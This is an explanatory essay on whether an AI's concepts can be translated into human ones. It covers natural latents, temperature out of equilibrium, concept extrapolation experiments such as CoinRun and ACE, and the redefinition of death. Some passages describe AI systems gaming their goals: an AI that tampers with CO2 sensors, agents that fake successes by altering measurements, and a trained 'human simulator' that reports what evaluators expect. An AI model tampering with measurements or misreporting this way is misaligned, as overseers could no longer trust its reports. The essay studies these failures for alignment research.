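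"The rest" also includes clear cases that the reporter has failed to solve. Suppose a thief hides the diamond behind machinery so complicated that the reporter can't interpret the predictor's account of it. The reporter outputs "ambiguous", as it does for the rebuilt diamond. A planner that looks only for a clear "yes" can treat both cases alike, but the engineers can't tell whether a better reporter would have found the diamond.

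## The view that shared structure in the world decides which concepts translate

Christiano and colleagues assume that a correct concept map exists for the questions they care about. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which someone could prove that such a map exists. Their conditions are that people can read a concept's value from any one of several parts of the world, and that this value explains everything those parts have in common. If both hold, any other model that fully explains what the parts have in common must contain the concept in some form, however strange the model looks.

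### Two models that make the same predictions

A latent is a variable in a world model that explains observations but can't be observed directly. For example, when light reaches Ana's eyes, she infers that there is a tree in front of her. An AI might explain the same light with very different latents.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, each building a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both observe X₁ and X₂, which could be two photographs of a street or two parts of a gas. They assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but Alice explains them with a latent Λᴬ and Bob with a latent Λᴮ. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that models can agree on every prediction and still have radically different internal structures. Wentworth accepts in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) that there might be no faithful mapping between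 a person's concepts and a neural network's, though he doesn't expect this.

Wentworth and Lorell are optimistic partly because translation often works. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could plausibly mean. Researchers find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and separately trained networks seem to develop similar representations. But today's networks may resemble people because they learn mostly from text and pictures that people made, and an AI that learned from very different data might not resemble them.

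If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, a concept map for Alice's concept is a function that takes Λᴮ and returns Λᴬ. Alice wants to be sure that such a function exists before she sees Bob's model.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Suppose someone rolls a die that may be loaded. The early rolls help to predict the later ones because they give clues about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the later rolls from the early ones, so the bias mediates between them.

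A latent is redundant if each observable is enough to work it out alone:

H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for each j

Here H(Λ | Xⱼ) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xⱼ, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. ε is a small permitted error, which is zero in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of small patches from a picture of a bike. Any one patch shows the bike's colour, so the colour is redundant.

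Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. X₁ mediates between itself and X₂, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant because people can know it without looking at anything. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. It explains all the dependence between the parts, and people can read everything it contains from each part separately.

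### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The main theorem concerns two latents that may come from unrelated models. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

Anyone who knows Λ must also be able to work out Λ′. Suppose someone could know Λ and still not know whether Λ′ was red or blue. Because Λ′ is redundant, X₁ alone reveals its colour, and so does X₂ alone. Given Λ, then, X₁ might indicate either colour, and so might X₂. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so X₁ would sometimes indicate red while X₂ indicated blue. This can't happen, because they both reveal the colour of the same Λ′.

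The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is only approximately redundant, because the batches can have different majorities when the coin is nearly fair. The average uncertainty about one batch's majority, given the other batch, is 0.058 bits. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

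### The translation theorem

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. If Bob's latent mediates between the same observables, it determines hers, so a concept map from his terms to hers exists. Alice doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's model.

She can't get this guarantee any other way. Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each mediates. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

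So Alice can guarantee that her latent translates if and only if it is natural, under three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and assign the same probabilities to them.
- Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in her model.
- Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in his model.

A reader of *Natural Latents* pointed out that the "only if" half needs the second assumption. Without it, Alice's latent could be a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but carries no information.

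The first assumption limits the guarantee for advanced AI. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other parts of the world. People want a powerful AI partly because it predicts things they can't, so the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that people already predict as well as the AI does. These may include diamonds and chairs, but probably not a novel machine that the AI designed.

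Even with the theorem, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. In the vault example, the theorem could show that a direct translator exists, but training might still produce a human simulator.

Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to cover more concepts. An earlier version of their theory used a weaker form of redundancy, which gives less satisfying guarantees. Each part may leave some doubt about the latent, as long as the other parts wouldn't reduce that doubt. In the online post of *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, even if the conditions hold only approximately. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof and said the problem was still open.

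### Two sensors and a hidden bit

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and hides the result, Λ. Two sensors each read the result without error. Each reading Xⱼ reveals Λ, so H(Λ | Xⱼ) is zero. Someone who knows Λ knows both readings, so seeing one gives them no new information about the other. The hidden result is a natural latent, and any model that fully explains why the sensors agree must contain it in some form.

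Now suppose each sensor makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the other. The result still mediates, because the mistakes have nothing to do with each other. But a single reading leaves considerable doubt about the coin:

H(Λ | Xⱼ) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Almost half of the original bit of uncertainty remains, so redundancy fails. Bob could ignore the coin and use the first sensor's reading as his latent. His model would include the fact that the second sensor agrees with the first 82% of the time, and it would predict the pair of readings exactly as well as Alice's model. But nobody could reliably recover the coin's result from his latent, because that reading is wrong one time in ten.

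Choosing a different latent wouldn't give Alice an exact guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent requires some function of X₁ that always equals some function of X₂. With unreliable sensors, all four combinations of readings occur, so the only functions that always match are constants, which don't explain why the sensors agree more often than chance.

The question "was it heads?" still has a right answer even though no natural latent exists, because the coin landed one way or the other. If Bob's model happens to include a variable for the coin, the translation is easy. Alice has lost only the guarantee that she could translate the question whatever model Bob had.

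More data can restore redundancy. Suppose each sensor takes eleven readings, each with an independent 10% chance of error, and Alice treats all eleven as one observable. The majority of the eleven is wrong only about three times in 10,000, and H(Λ | Xⱼ) falls below 0.004 bits. The hidden result is now very close to being a natural latent, although nothing about the coin has changed. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping for repeated rolls of a die. So redundancy may fail because each part contains too little data, and that kind of failure is no reason to think the concept is unsettled.

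### Temperature in a gas at equilibrium

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. One chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, if the chunk contains a great many molecules. Collisions between molecules are chaotic, so once we know the temperature, the exact state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant one. The temperature is therefore redundant over the chunks and mediates between them, at least approximately.

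Physicists have their own argument that temperature is a consistent concept, which Puglisi, Sarracino and Vulpiani (2017), in *Temperature in and out of equilibrium*, set out. It starts from the zeroth law of thermodynamics: if systems A and B are each in thermal equilibrium with a third system, C, they are in equilibrium with each other. Each system has a pressure P and a volume V. Since A is in equilibrium with C, it's possible to calculate C's pressure from P_A, V_A and V_C. Since B is in equilibrium with C, it's also possible to calculate it from P_B, V_B and V_C. The two results must be equal. But whether A and B are in equilibrium with each other depends only on their own pressures and volumes, so V_C has to drop out. What remains is

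φ₁(P_A, V_A) = φ₂(P_B, V_B)

Physicists can calculate temperature from A alone or from B alone and get the same result. The equation has the same form as Wentworth and Lorell's requirement that a function of X₁ always equal a function of X₂. The zeroth law establishes only the redundancy, and mediation needs the separate argument from chaos.

This is also why very different thermometers agree. *How to define temperature in active systems?* (Hecht, Caprini and colleagues, 2024) mentions thermometers that use the expansion of a liquid, infrared radiation and the pressure of a vapour. At equilibrium, theory connects all these effects to the same temperature.

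### Temperature away from equilibrium

According to *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026), temperature is an equilibrium concept. Physicists who want to use it outside equilibrium have to specify how they measure it, and different measurements often lead to different definitions.

Hecht and colleagues compared eight definitions of temperature for active particles, which propel themselves as swimming bacteria do, to see how far the definitions diverge. Some use the particles' speeds, some use their positions, and others use how fast the particles spread out or how they respond to a push. At equilibrium, all eight definitions give the temperature of the surroundings.

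In computer simulations of particles that propel themselves, the definitions fell into two groups. The kinetic temperature, which measures how much the particles' velocities vary, belongs to the first group. For particles that don't interact, it is approximately

k_B T_kin = k_B T_b + m v₀² α

where T_b is the temperature of the surroundings, m is a particle's mass, v₀ is its swimming speed and k_B is a physical constant. The number α lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when a particle keeps swimming in one direction for much longer than drag would take to stop it. In that case, doubling the particles' mass roughly doubles the second term. Temperatures in the other group, including one that measures how fast the particles spread out, hardly depend on mass at all. So two working thermometers can disagree, and improving them won't help.

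The differences can be very large. Puglisi and colleagues calculate that for typical microscopic swimmers, the temperature based on spreading is often 1,000 times the temperature of the water or more. In water at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, a factor of 1,000 gives an effective temperature of 300,000 kelvin. They also describe a model of a suddenly cooled magnet. The fast jitter inside its magnetic regions soon reaches the temperature of the surroundings, while the slow growth of the regions has an infinite effective temperature.

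The definitions can still agree when a system is out of equilibrium. Hecht and colleagues found that they give similar values when the particles are heavy or change direction quickly, even if the particles swim hard. Definitions within each group also stay close over a wide range of conditions. "Temperature" therefore remains valid well beyond a gas at rest, and physicists had to calculate where it stops being valid.

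The definitions are competing extensions of the concept of temperature, and they can disagree even when a natural latent still exists. In a large, steady and evenly mixed suspension of bacteria, every spoonful could be enough to determine both the kinetic temperature and the spreading temperature. Both numbers could then be part of a natural latent, and an AI could report both correctly, but people would still have to decide which one "the temperature" means.

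The structure of the world can also make one concept correspond to two quantities. Puglisi and colleagues describe an ideal two-dimensional fluid that conserves a second quantity as well as energy. Its equilibrium state has two parameters that play the role of temperature. Every fact about the fluid is settled, but a person who asks for its temperature wrongly assumes that it has only one.

In the opposite case, there may be no shared value but also no puzzle. A metal rod that is hot at one end and cold at the other has no single temperature that people can read from both halves. But physicists can usually treat each small piece as if it were at equilibrium, so the question "how hot is it here?" has a clear answer.

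### What the theorem implies about the two failures

Suppose an AI monitors a sealed tank of gas at equilibrium and reports 300 kelvin when the gas is at 350. The temperature is a natural latent over parts of the gas. If the AI's model fully explains how those parts are related, its variables determine the right answer, so the error is in how the temperature is read from them. This is a failed translation, and engineers have good reason to keep looking for a better one.

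This reasoning works only if the natural latent is what the person meant. Metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature because it draws heat from the skin faster. If someone asks which is colder, an AI that answers "neither" is right about the temperature but wrong about how the materials feel. Puglisi and colleagues quote a 1615 letter in which Sagredo tells Galileo that, according to the new instruments, well water is colder in winter than in summer, though it feels warmer in winter. Sagredo trusted the instruments. It was sensible to use "cold" for what they measured, since a thermometer's reading is a better guide to how the water will affect other things, but the theorem doesn't require anyone to use the word that way.

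We can conclude much less when no natural latent exists, because the concept may still be determinate. In many countries, people legally become adults at midnight on their eighteenth birthday. Nobody's face or voice changes at midnight, so neither shows exactly which side of the line a person is on. The legal boundary is therefore not natural over faces and voices, and a model of them doesn't need to include it. The law still gives a definite answer, which an AI can report if it knows the person's date of birth.

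Whether a concept has a natural latent also depends on which observables people choose. A passport and a school record may each contain a person's date of birth, so someone could work out legal adulthood from either document. Legal adulthood is therefore redundant over the documents but not over faces and voices, although the law is the same in both cases. So the lack of a natural latent over one set of observables is weak evidence that a concept is indeterminate.

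The theorem guarantees even less about rare cases. Its errors are averages over everything Alice and Bob expect to see, so a very unlikely event hardly affects them. Suppose a machine has copied the person in one case out of a million. The body rule and the memory rule for who counts as Ana differ only in such cases. Someone who knows the answer under one rule has at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the answer under the other. If the theorem permits an error of that size, it doesn't distinguish between the rules. A concept map could meet the theorem's conditions almost perfectly and still give arbitrary answers about every copied person.

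If copying became common, both rules might correspond to natural latents. The woman in Paris and the woman in the room both carry the memories and bodily structure that the machine scanned. This pattern is a plausible natural latent over the two women because it can be learned from either one, and what has happened to them since the scan may be largely independent. A particular body's history could be a natural latent over other observables, such as pictures of the woman in Paris on successive days that all show the same fresh scar. The AI could then translate "has Ana's pattern" and "has Ana's body" without difficulty, but that wouldn't settle which of the two makes someone Ana.

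### Values that refer to nothing real

Wentworth had already raised a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and this includes strangers they will never meet. So what people value depends on latent variables in their own world models, and those variables may not match anything real. For example, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts or want a perpetual motion machine.

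Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. He calls this the pointers problem because latent variables feel to people like pointers to real things. A helpful AI may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but the things the person values may not be defined in a better one.

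In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide happens in a distant country. People rank that world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they don't notice the genocide. The AI concludes that people mainly want to keep mass killings out of the news. Wentworth points out that even the natural-seeming diagnosis, that the AI has confused people's estimate of how good a world is with how good it really is, assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because it assumes that there is a real value that the estimate can get wrong.

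The concept of a tree is a more promising candidate for translation. Trees form a pattern that occurs in many places, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise this pattern, because it helps with prediction. Natural latents make this idea precise by providing a way to check whether a latent corresponds to something that other models must also contain.

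But a latent can pass this check even if the concept behind it is empty. Suppose a family hears creaking in the attic and in the hall on the same nights, and explains it by a ghost that walks through the house. They can infer from the noise in either place whether the ghost is walking, and the ghost explains everything the noises have in common, so their latent is natural. If an AI predicts the same noises but explains them by wind, the theorem guarantees that "the ghost is walking" translates into the AI's terms as "it is windy".

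This translation accounts for the noises perfectly, but it is useless to a family that wants the ghost to be happy, because wind has no feelings. The theorem matches latents by the information they carry about the observables, but "ghost" was also meant to describe someone who could suffer. Christiano and colleagues faced the same choice when they let "miasma" stand for whatever causes clusters of illness. A successful translation of this kind can hide the fact that there is no ghost, which is what people most need to hear.

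### Chairs, honesty and other difficult concepts

Critics have asked how many human concepts the theory covers. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning to the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and connecting them to the mathematics too loosely. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate about AI concerns values like these. The post proposes a set of test concepts that includes a particular ball (Bluey), a particular dog (Fido), monogamy and consciousness. It doesn't try to construct the latents, so it identifies a gap in the evidence rather than a counterexample.

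One reader suggested a harder case, doubting that "chair" is natural because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An AI that never sits might have no use for the concept. Yet people correctly answer "is there a chair in the room?" every day, and an AI that knows how people sit could do so too. If "chair" isn't natural, it is another unnatural concept that is still mostly clear.

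The discussion of "honesty" is more worrying for designers who want honest AI. A person who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but one reader hesitated to call this dishonest because people don't think of ants as partners in communication, and worried that a superintelligent AI might regard people the same way. Another reader compared an ambush in war with waving a white flag to lure enemies into a trap. Each deceives the enemy, but the false surrender also damages a signal that both sides want to preserve. A third thought that the word "honesty" implies approval, so people hesitate to apply "dishonest" to deception they approve of. If so, learning to use the word would require knowing what the speaker approves of as well as who deceives whom.

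Purposes may affect simpler concepts too. One reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentioned studies in which people grouped objects by shape while dogs relied more on size and texture. The author agreed that an agent's goals and senses will influence its concepts, but hoped that some concepts are so useful that nearly every agent will develop them. Experiments could test this claim, but the theorem doesn't establish it. It shows that certain concepts would translate if they met its conditions, and someone still has to check whether "honesty" does.

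Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation approaches the same problem by starting from the questions agents need to answer. *Condensation* (Abram Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps answer. Visitors often ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook labeled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

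Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained these equations, a clerk who fetched both would carry the same material twice, so it is more efficient to put the equations in a separate notebook with both labels. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents. Eisenstat proved that if two people each organise the same material almost as efficiently as possible, their latents will approximately match, so they can translate between their concepts.

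This allows for more kinds of concept than a single natural latent does, because some notebooks serve every question, some serve a few and some only one. Demski thinks Wentworth's theory leaves out information relevant to only one question, since a natural latent has to be present in many places. But very efficient organisation isn't always possible, and Eisenstat's cleanest results are about the best case.

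*Condensation and Relevance* points out that both theories assume the agents share a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and then try to show that they will also share more abstract concepts. Demski prefers to think of the given variables in condensation as questions that interest the agents. On this reading, a person and an AI should develop matching concepts if they need to answer the same questions. An AI that has to find somewhere for people to sit would have a reason to form a concept of chairs, but an AI that only manages a power grid might not, even if it had seen many chairs.

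## The view that unsettled concepts should be extended or decided

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem leaves open whether Ana's body or her pattern makes someone Ana. Some AI researchers and philosophers think that, when a question like this is open, someone should look for the best way to extend the concept to the new case and, if no way is best, choose one.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

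People once defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. With modern surgery, a patient's heart can stop without the other two following, and the patient may be out of bed the next day. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

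Franklin and colleagues use the term model splintering for what happens when conditions change so much that definitions and concepts that used to work no longer do. If a goal depends on such a concept, the goal may become invalid too, which they call value splintering. Their remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is itself a goal or a value, they call it value extrapolation.

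These definitions cover both failed translation and indeterminacy. Suppose an AI has the goal of reducing carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, and tampers with the sensors. The readings no longer match the amount of gas, but anyone who knew about the tampering would say the amount hadn't fallen. It is harder to say whether a person with a ruined brain is dead if doctors have learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues expect that people would then have to change the definition of death again.

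Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's writers, puts easy and hard cases on a single scale in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other end are changes in people's basic theory of what the world contains, where it may be very unclear what to do.

### Why a concept may have one extension or several

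Armstrong gives energy as an example of a concept with one clear extension. Relativity changed what physicists mean by the word, but the old concept had only one real extension (he mentions general relativity as a possible exception). Temperature has at least two, because both the physical quantity and the sensation of heat developed from remarks such as "it's hot today".

A concept may also have no successor. Armstrong thinks that nothing in modern science continues the ancient Greek elements of air and fire, though people still predict, as the Greeks did, that a stone will sink in a pond. Filan objected that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree on what the words refer to. Both can be right, since a concept may stay in everyday use after losing the theory behind it.

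Armstrong argues that old concepts are easy to extend when they roughly approximated something simple in the world, as many concepts in physics did. Human values probably don't, because they aren't fragments of a single well-defined function that someone could recover. He concludes that no theory guarantees that people can extend their values successfully or shows that they must fail. Physics is less tidy than this suggests, since temperature has rival definitions for swimming bacteria.

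His favourite moral example is the statement that "all men are created equal". The men who signed it did not intend women to vote, but he sees the suffragettes' cause as a fairly direct development of their words. He also thinks human rights have been easy to extend because there is a wide gap between humans and other animals. The fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is unclear. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, there would be many more disputes. People could respond to such borderline cases by drawing the boundary generously, or they could avoid creating them, which changes the world to fit the concept.

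### Generating candidates and combining them

Armstrong and his colleagues use a method with two stages, which also appear in the machine-learning paper *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Engineers first train several functions that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers about new ones. They then select one function using further information, such as a few labels for the new examples.

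For instance, an AI might learn from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the word always match, so the AI has no reason to distinguish them. When it sees a smiling face with "sad" printed on it, it should produce two candidates for what its reward was about, the expression and the word.

The new cases determine which candidates are worth considering. Armstrong describes a set of images that each show a handwritten 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve and stroke could also explain the labels. If the new images show a 0 above a 1, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If the images instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different candidates matter.

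Armstrong thinks that producing the right candidate goal is harder than choosing it. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people and is undecided between making people happy and making more videos. Most of the problem is already solved, because someone can tell it which goal they meant. But he regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems. A more advanced AI might instead look for actions that do fairly well on every candidate goal.

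One formula for this is R = log(R₁) + log(R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are a plan's scores under the two candidates. Suppose the AI has ten units of resources, and each unit can either make one person happy or produce 100 videos. R₁ counts happy people and R₂ counts videos. The table compares the formula with a plain average, using natural logarithms.

| Units for people / videos | R₁ | R₂ | Average | log(R₁) + log(R₂) |
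|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | −∞ |
| 5 / 5 | 5 | 500 | 252.5 | 7.8 |
| 9 / 1 | 9 | 100 | 54.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 / 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −∞ |

An AI that maximised the average would make only videos, because they take few resources to make. The logarithm prevents this because doubling either score adds the same amount, about 0.7, however large the score already is, so the AI gains most by improving whichever score is low. Even if each unit of resources made a million videos, the best plan would still be an even split, which would put half the resources into videos that nobody wanted but would make five people happy.

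The formula also rules out any option that scores zero on either candidate, because a zero makes the total minus infinity. If the machine must take Ana apart to send her abroad, the trip scores zero under the rule that Ana is her body. A conservative AI would never allow the trip, however high it scored under the memory rule. The alarm that Christiano and colleagues proposed has the same result, and the same drawback if the memory rule is right.

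The method fails when the candidates are opposed. Filan imagines a person who wants a high bank balance. On one candidate extension, the person will want a low balance once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Suppose the balance B can be anything from 0 to 100, and one candidate scores it as B while the other scores it as 100 − B. The formula selects a balance of 50, halfway between the best and worst outcomes on both candidates. Armstrong agrees that the conservative mix can't handle strictly antagonistic values and calls it more a placeholder than a full method.

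Armstrong would rather exclude the blockchain candidate from the start. Nothing in the person's behaviour suggests such a reversal, the rest of human values don't suddenly reverse, and people would reject the idea if asked. These are good reasons, but someone then has to judge which candidates are reasonable before the AI combines them. Armstrong accepts that programmers may build their own values into the process without noticing.

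### What tests of the method found

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a simple platform game of the same name. The player runs through a level, avoids monsters and lava, and collects a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The test levels put the coin in random places.

They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 new ones. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, barely better than a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping (55.5%). The standard agent would run past the coin and then jump against the right-hand wall.

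Their own agent explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward, and its algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. The researchers proposed that a person could look at one picture typical of each and pick the correct one, which would give the agent a single bit of information. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. A "prudent" agent, which maximised the average of the two rewards without this help, collected it in 65.4%. This result supports pursuing both candidates, though the agent maximised the average of the rewards and not the sum of their logarithms.

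This is a real improvement, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The game is also an easy case for human feedback, because a picture can show the difference between a coin and a wall. People would find it much harder to choose between two abstract concepts inside an AI's world model. The choice in the game also has a right answer, since the designers meant the coin to be the goal. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct a misunderstood goal, but it doesn't test what happens when people's concept leaves the goal unsettled.

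Asking for help also depends on noticing that something is wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a CoinRun agent that could ask an expert what to do when it was unsure. This worked better than never asking, but the agent usually asked only after it had passed the coin and reached the wall. Asking at random times worked as well or better. The agent's internal state didn't seem to represent the coin, presumably because getting the coin and going right had never been separate goals in training. Such an agent can't warn people when the two goals start to differ.

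*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the algorithm for classifying images and text. It trains several classifiers on the same labelled examples, finds the unlabelled examples on which they disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those. They can still agree on all the others.

One of their tests used photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background, with training labels only for the bird. With ordinary training, a classifier identified the bird correctly 84.7% of the time, and its answers matched the background 63.1% of the time. ACE's best setting produced one classifier that was 92.8% accurate about the bird and another that was 90.7% accurate about the background. In their main comparison across six datasets, the researchers used the correct answers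 to work out which classifier matched which concept, so the comparison measures whether there was a classifier for each concept, not whether a system could choose between them.

ACE was also tested on a benchmark named after the diamond in the vault, where the task is to tell real successes from ones that an agent faked by tampering with measurements. ACE scored within 1% of the best existing method without using the measurements that the agent might have tampered with.

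According to Daniels and colleagues, the method has two main limitations. Engineers must assume a minimum for how often the concepts give different answers in the new data, and results suffer if the assumption is wrong. Classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had found similar problems with two earlier methods. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data differed from what a method handled best. Producing more than two candidates brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues point out that if the right candidate is missing, care in the second stage cannot make up for it.

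Other work explains why it is risky to leave the choice to training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if the training situations fit both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. One such agent is ARC's human simulator, which can arise even if the evaluators never make a mistake during training. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on situations where the goals differ. This requires a reliable reward for the true goal in those situations, and the paper leaves to future work the case where the goal itself is underspecified there, as it is when a concept is indeterminate.

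### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses what people should do with their values when they learn that the world is not made of what they thought. In its example, people value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some despair because a universe of jiggling particles seems to contain no real warmth.

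The article recommends that people who discover that heat consists of moving particles go on valuing heat, since it was never an illusion. By default, if X turns out to be made of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X. If they preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before the discovery, they should still prefer it afterwards. The article calls this rescuing the utility function, and also applies it to happiness, which someone might dismiss as "just neurons firing", and to moral responsibility.

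A rescue is more complicated if the old concept combined different things. Suppose people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, then discovered that the two are different. They could decide that both are valuable, or the discovery could change how they feel about one of them. Learning more chemistry wouldn't settle which response to choose.

Even the simple rescue involves a choice. The article compares three agents. The first is confused, as people are, and wants to resolve the tension between its feelings and its understanding of physics. The second no longer cares about warmth at all, and the third values the motion of particles. The second and third are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so the first agent can't choose between them on consistency alone. The article calls this a degree of freedom. It argues for the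 third option by appealing to what confused people would find sensible, but doesn't claim to prove it.

People must also choose what to preserve. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that this fluid made warmth good. They could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, but it makes more sense to return to their feeling about warmth and drop the theory. The article's conclusion is more tentative for beliefs that don't rest on a factual mistake. Someone who believes in private property and then learns that all property consists of atoms can probably keep the belief.

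The default works well for heat because moving particles do what people expected heat to do, such as melting ice. It works less well for the family that wanted their ghost to be happy, because they shouldn't start caring whether the wind is happy when they learn that their ghost was wind. The article allows exceptions to its default, and this must be one of them. People can extend a concept only if the new thing has enough of what they cared about in the old one, and they may disagree about how much is enough.

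### Open texture and scientific decisions

Philosophers described such choices long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In "Verifiability" (1945), Friedrich Waismann argued that most concepts about the physical world have an open texture, meaning that no definition covers every possible case. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have no rule for deciding whether it is a cat, because they never needed one.

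Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. "Pink" has borderline cases now, and philosophers disagree about whether those cases have hidden answers. "Gold" may have no borderline cases now, but a substance could turn up that passes every test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. More precise rules can reduce vagueness, but they can't eliminate open texture because people can't foresee every case.

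Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam suggested how facts about the world could fill such gaps. On their view, a word like "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar samples, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. The word therefore applied only to H₂O even before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. If this is right, many questions that look unsettled have answers that scientists haven't found yet.

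Joseph LaPorte disputes this in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). He argues that the familiar samples usually belong to several natural groups, and earlier usage does not settle which one the word refers to. Chinese craftsmen had carved the mineral nephrite for thousands of years when a different mineral, jadeite, arrived from Burma. People noticed the difference and still came to call it jade. They could have refused without being mistaken about jade. LaPorte thinks "whales are not fish" has a similar history. Biologists discovered a great deal about whales, but excluding them from the fish was partly a decision about how to use the word.

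LaPorte's argument implies that an AI could know all the chemistry of jadeite, and everything about how people had used the word "jade" before jadeite arrived, and still be unable to work out whether jadeite was jade. It could only predict what people would decide. The argument doesn't make every scientific classification a decision, though. No reasonable refinement of "gold" would include iron pyrites, for example, however much they look like gold.

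### How doctors and lawmakers redefined death

*Defining Death Anew* describes death as a process with many intermediate stages, but societies need a single moment at which a patient becomes a corpse and the person's rights change. For most of history, people spent so little time between obvious life and obvious death that the choice of moment hardly mattered. In the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators became effective enough to keep air moving through the lungs of a patient whose brain had stopped working, and the heart went on beating. French doctors named this condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

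In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed treating such patients as dead. Its report, "A Definition of Irreversible Coma", listed signs that doctors could check. The patient does not respond even to intense pain, doesn't move or breathe, and has no reflexes. If the patient is on a ventilator, doctors switch it off for three minutes and watch for any attempt to breathe. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helps confirm the diagnosis. Doctors first rule out severe cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs, and they repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

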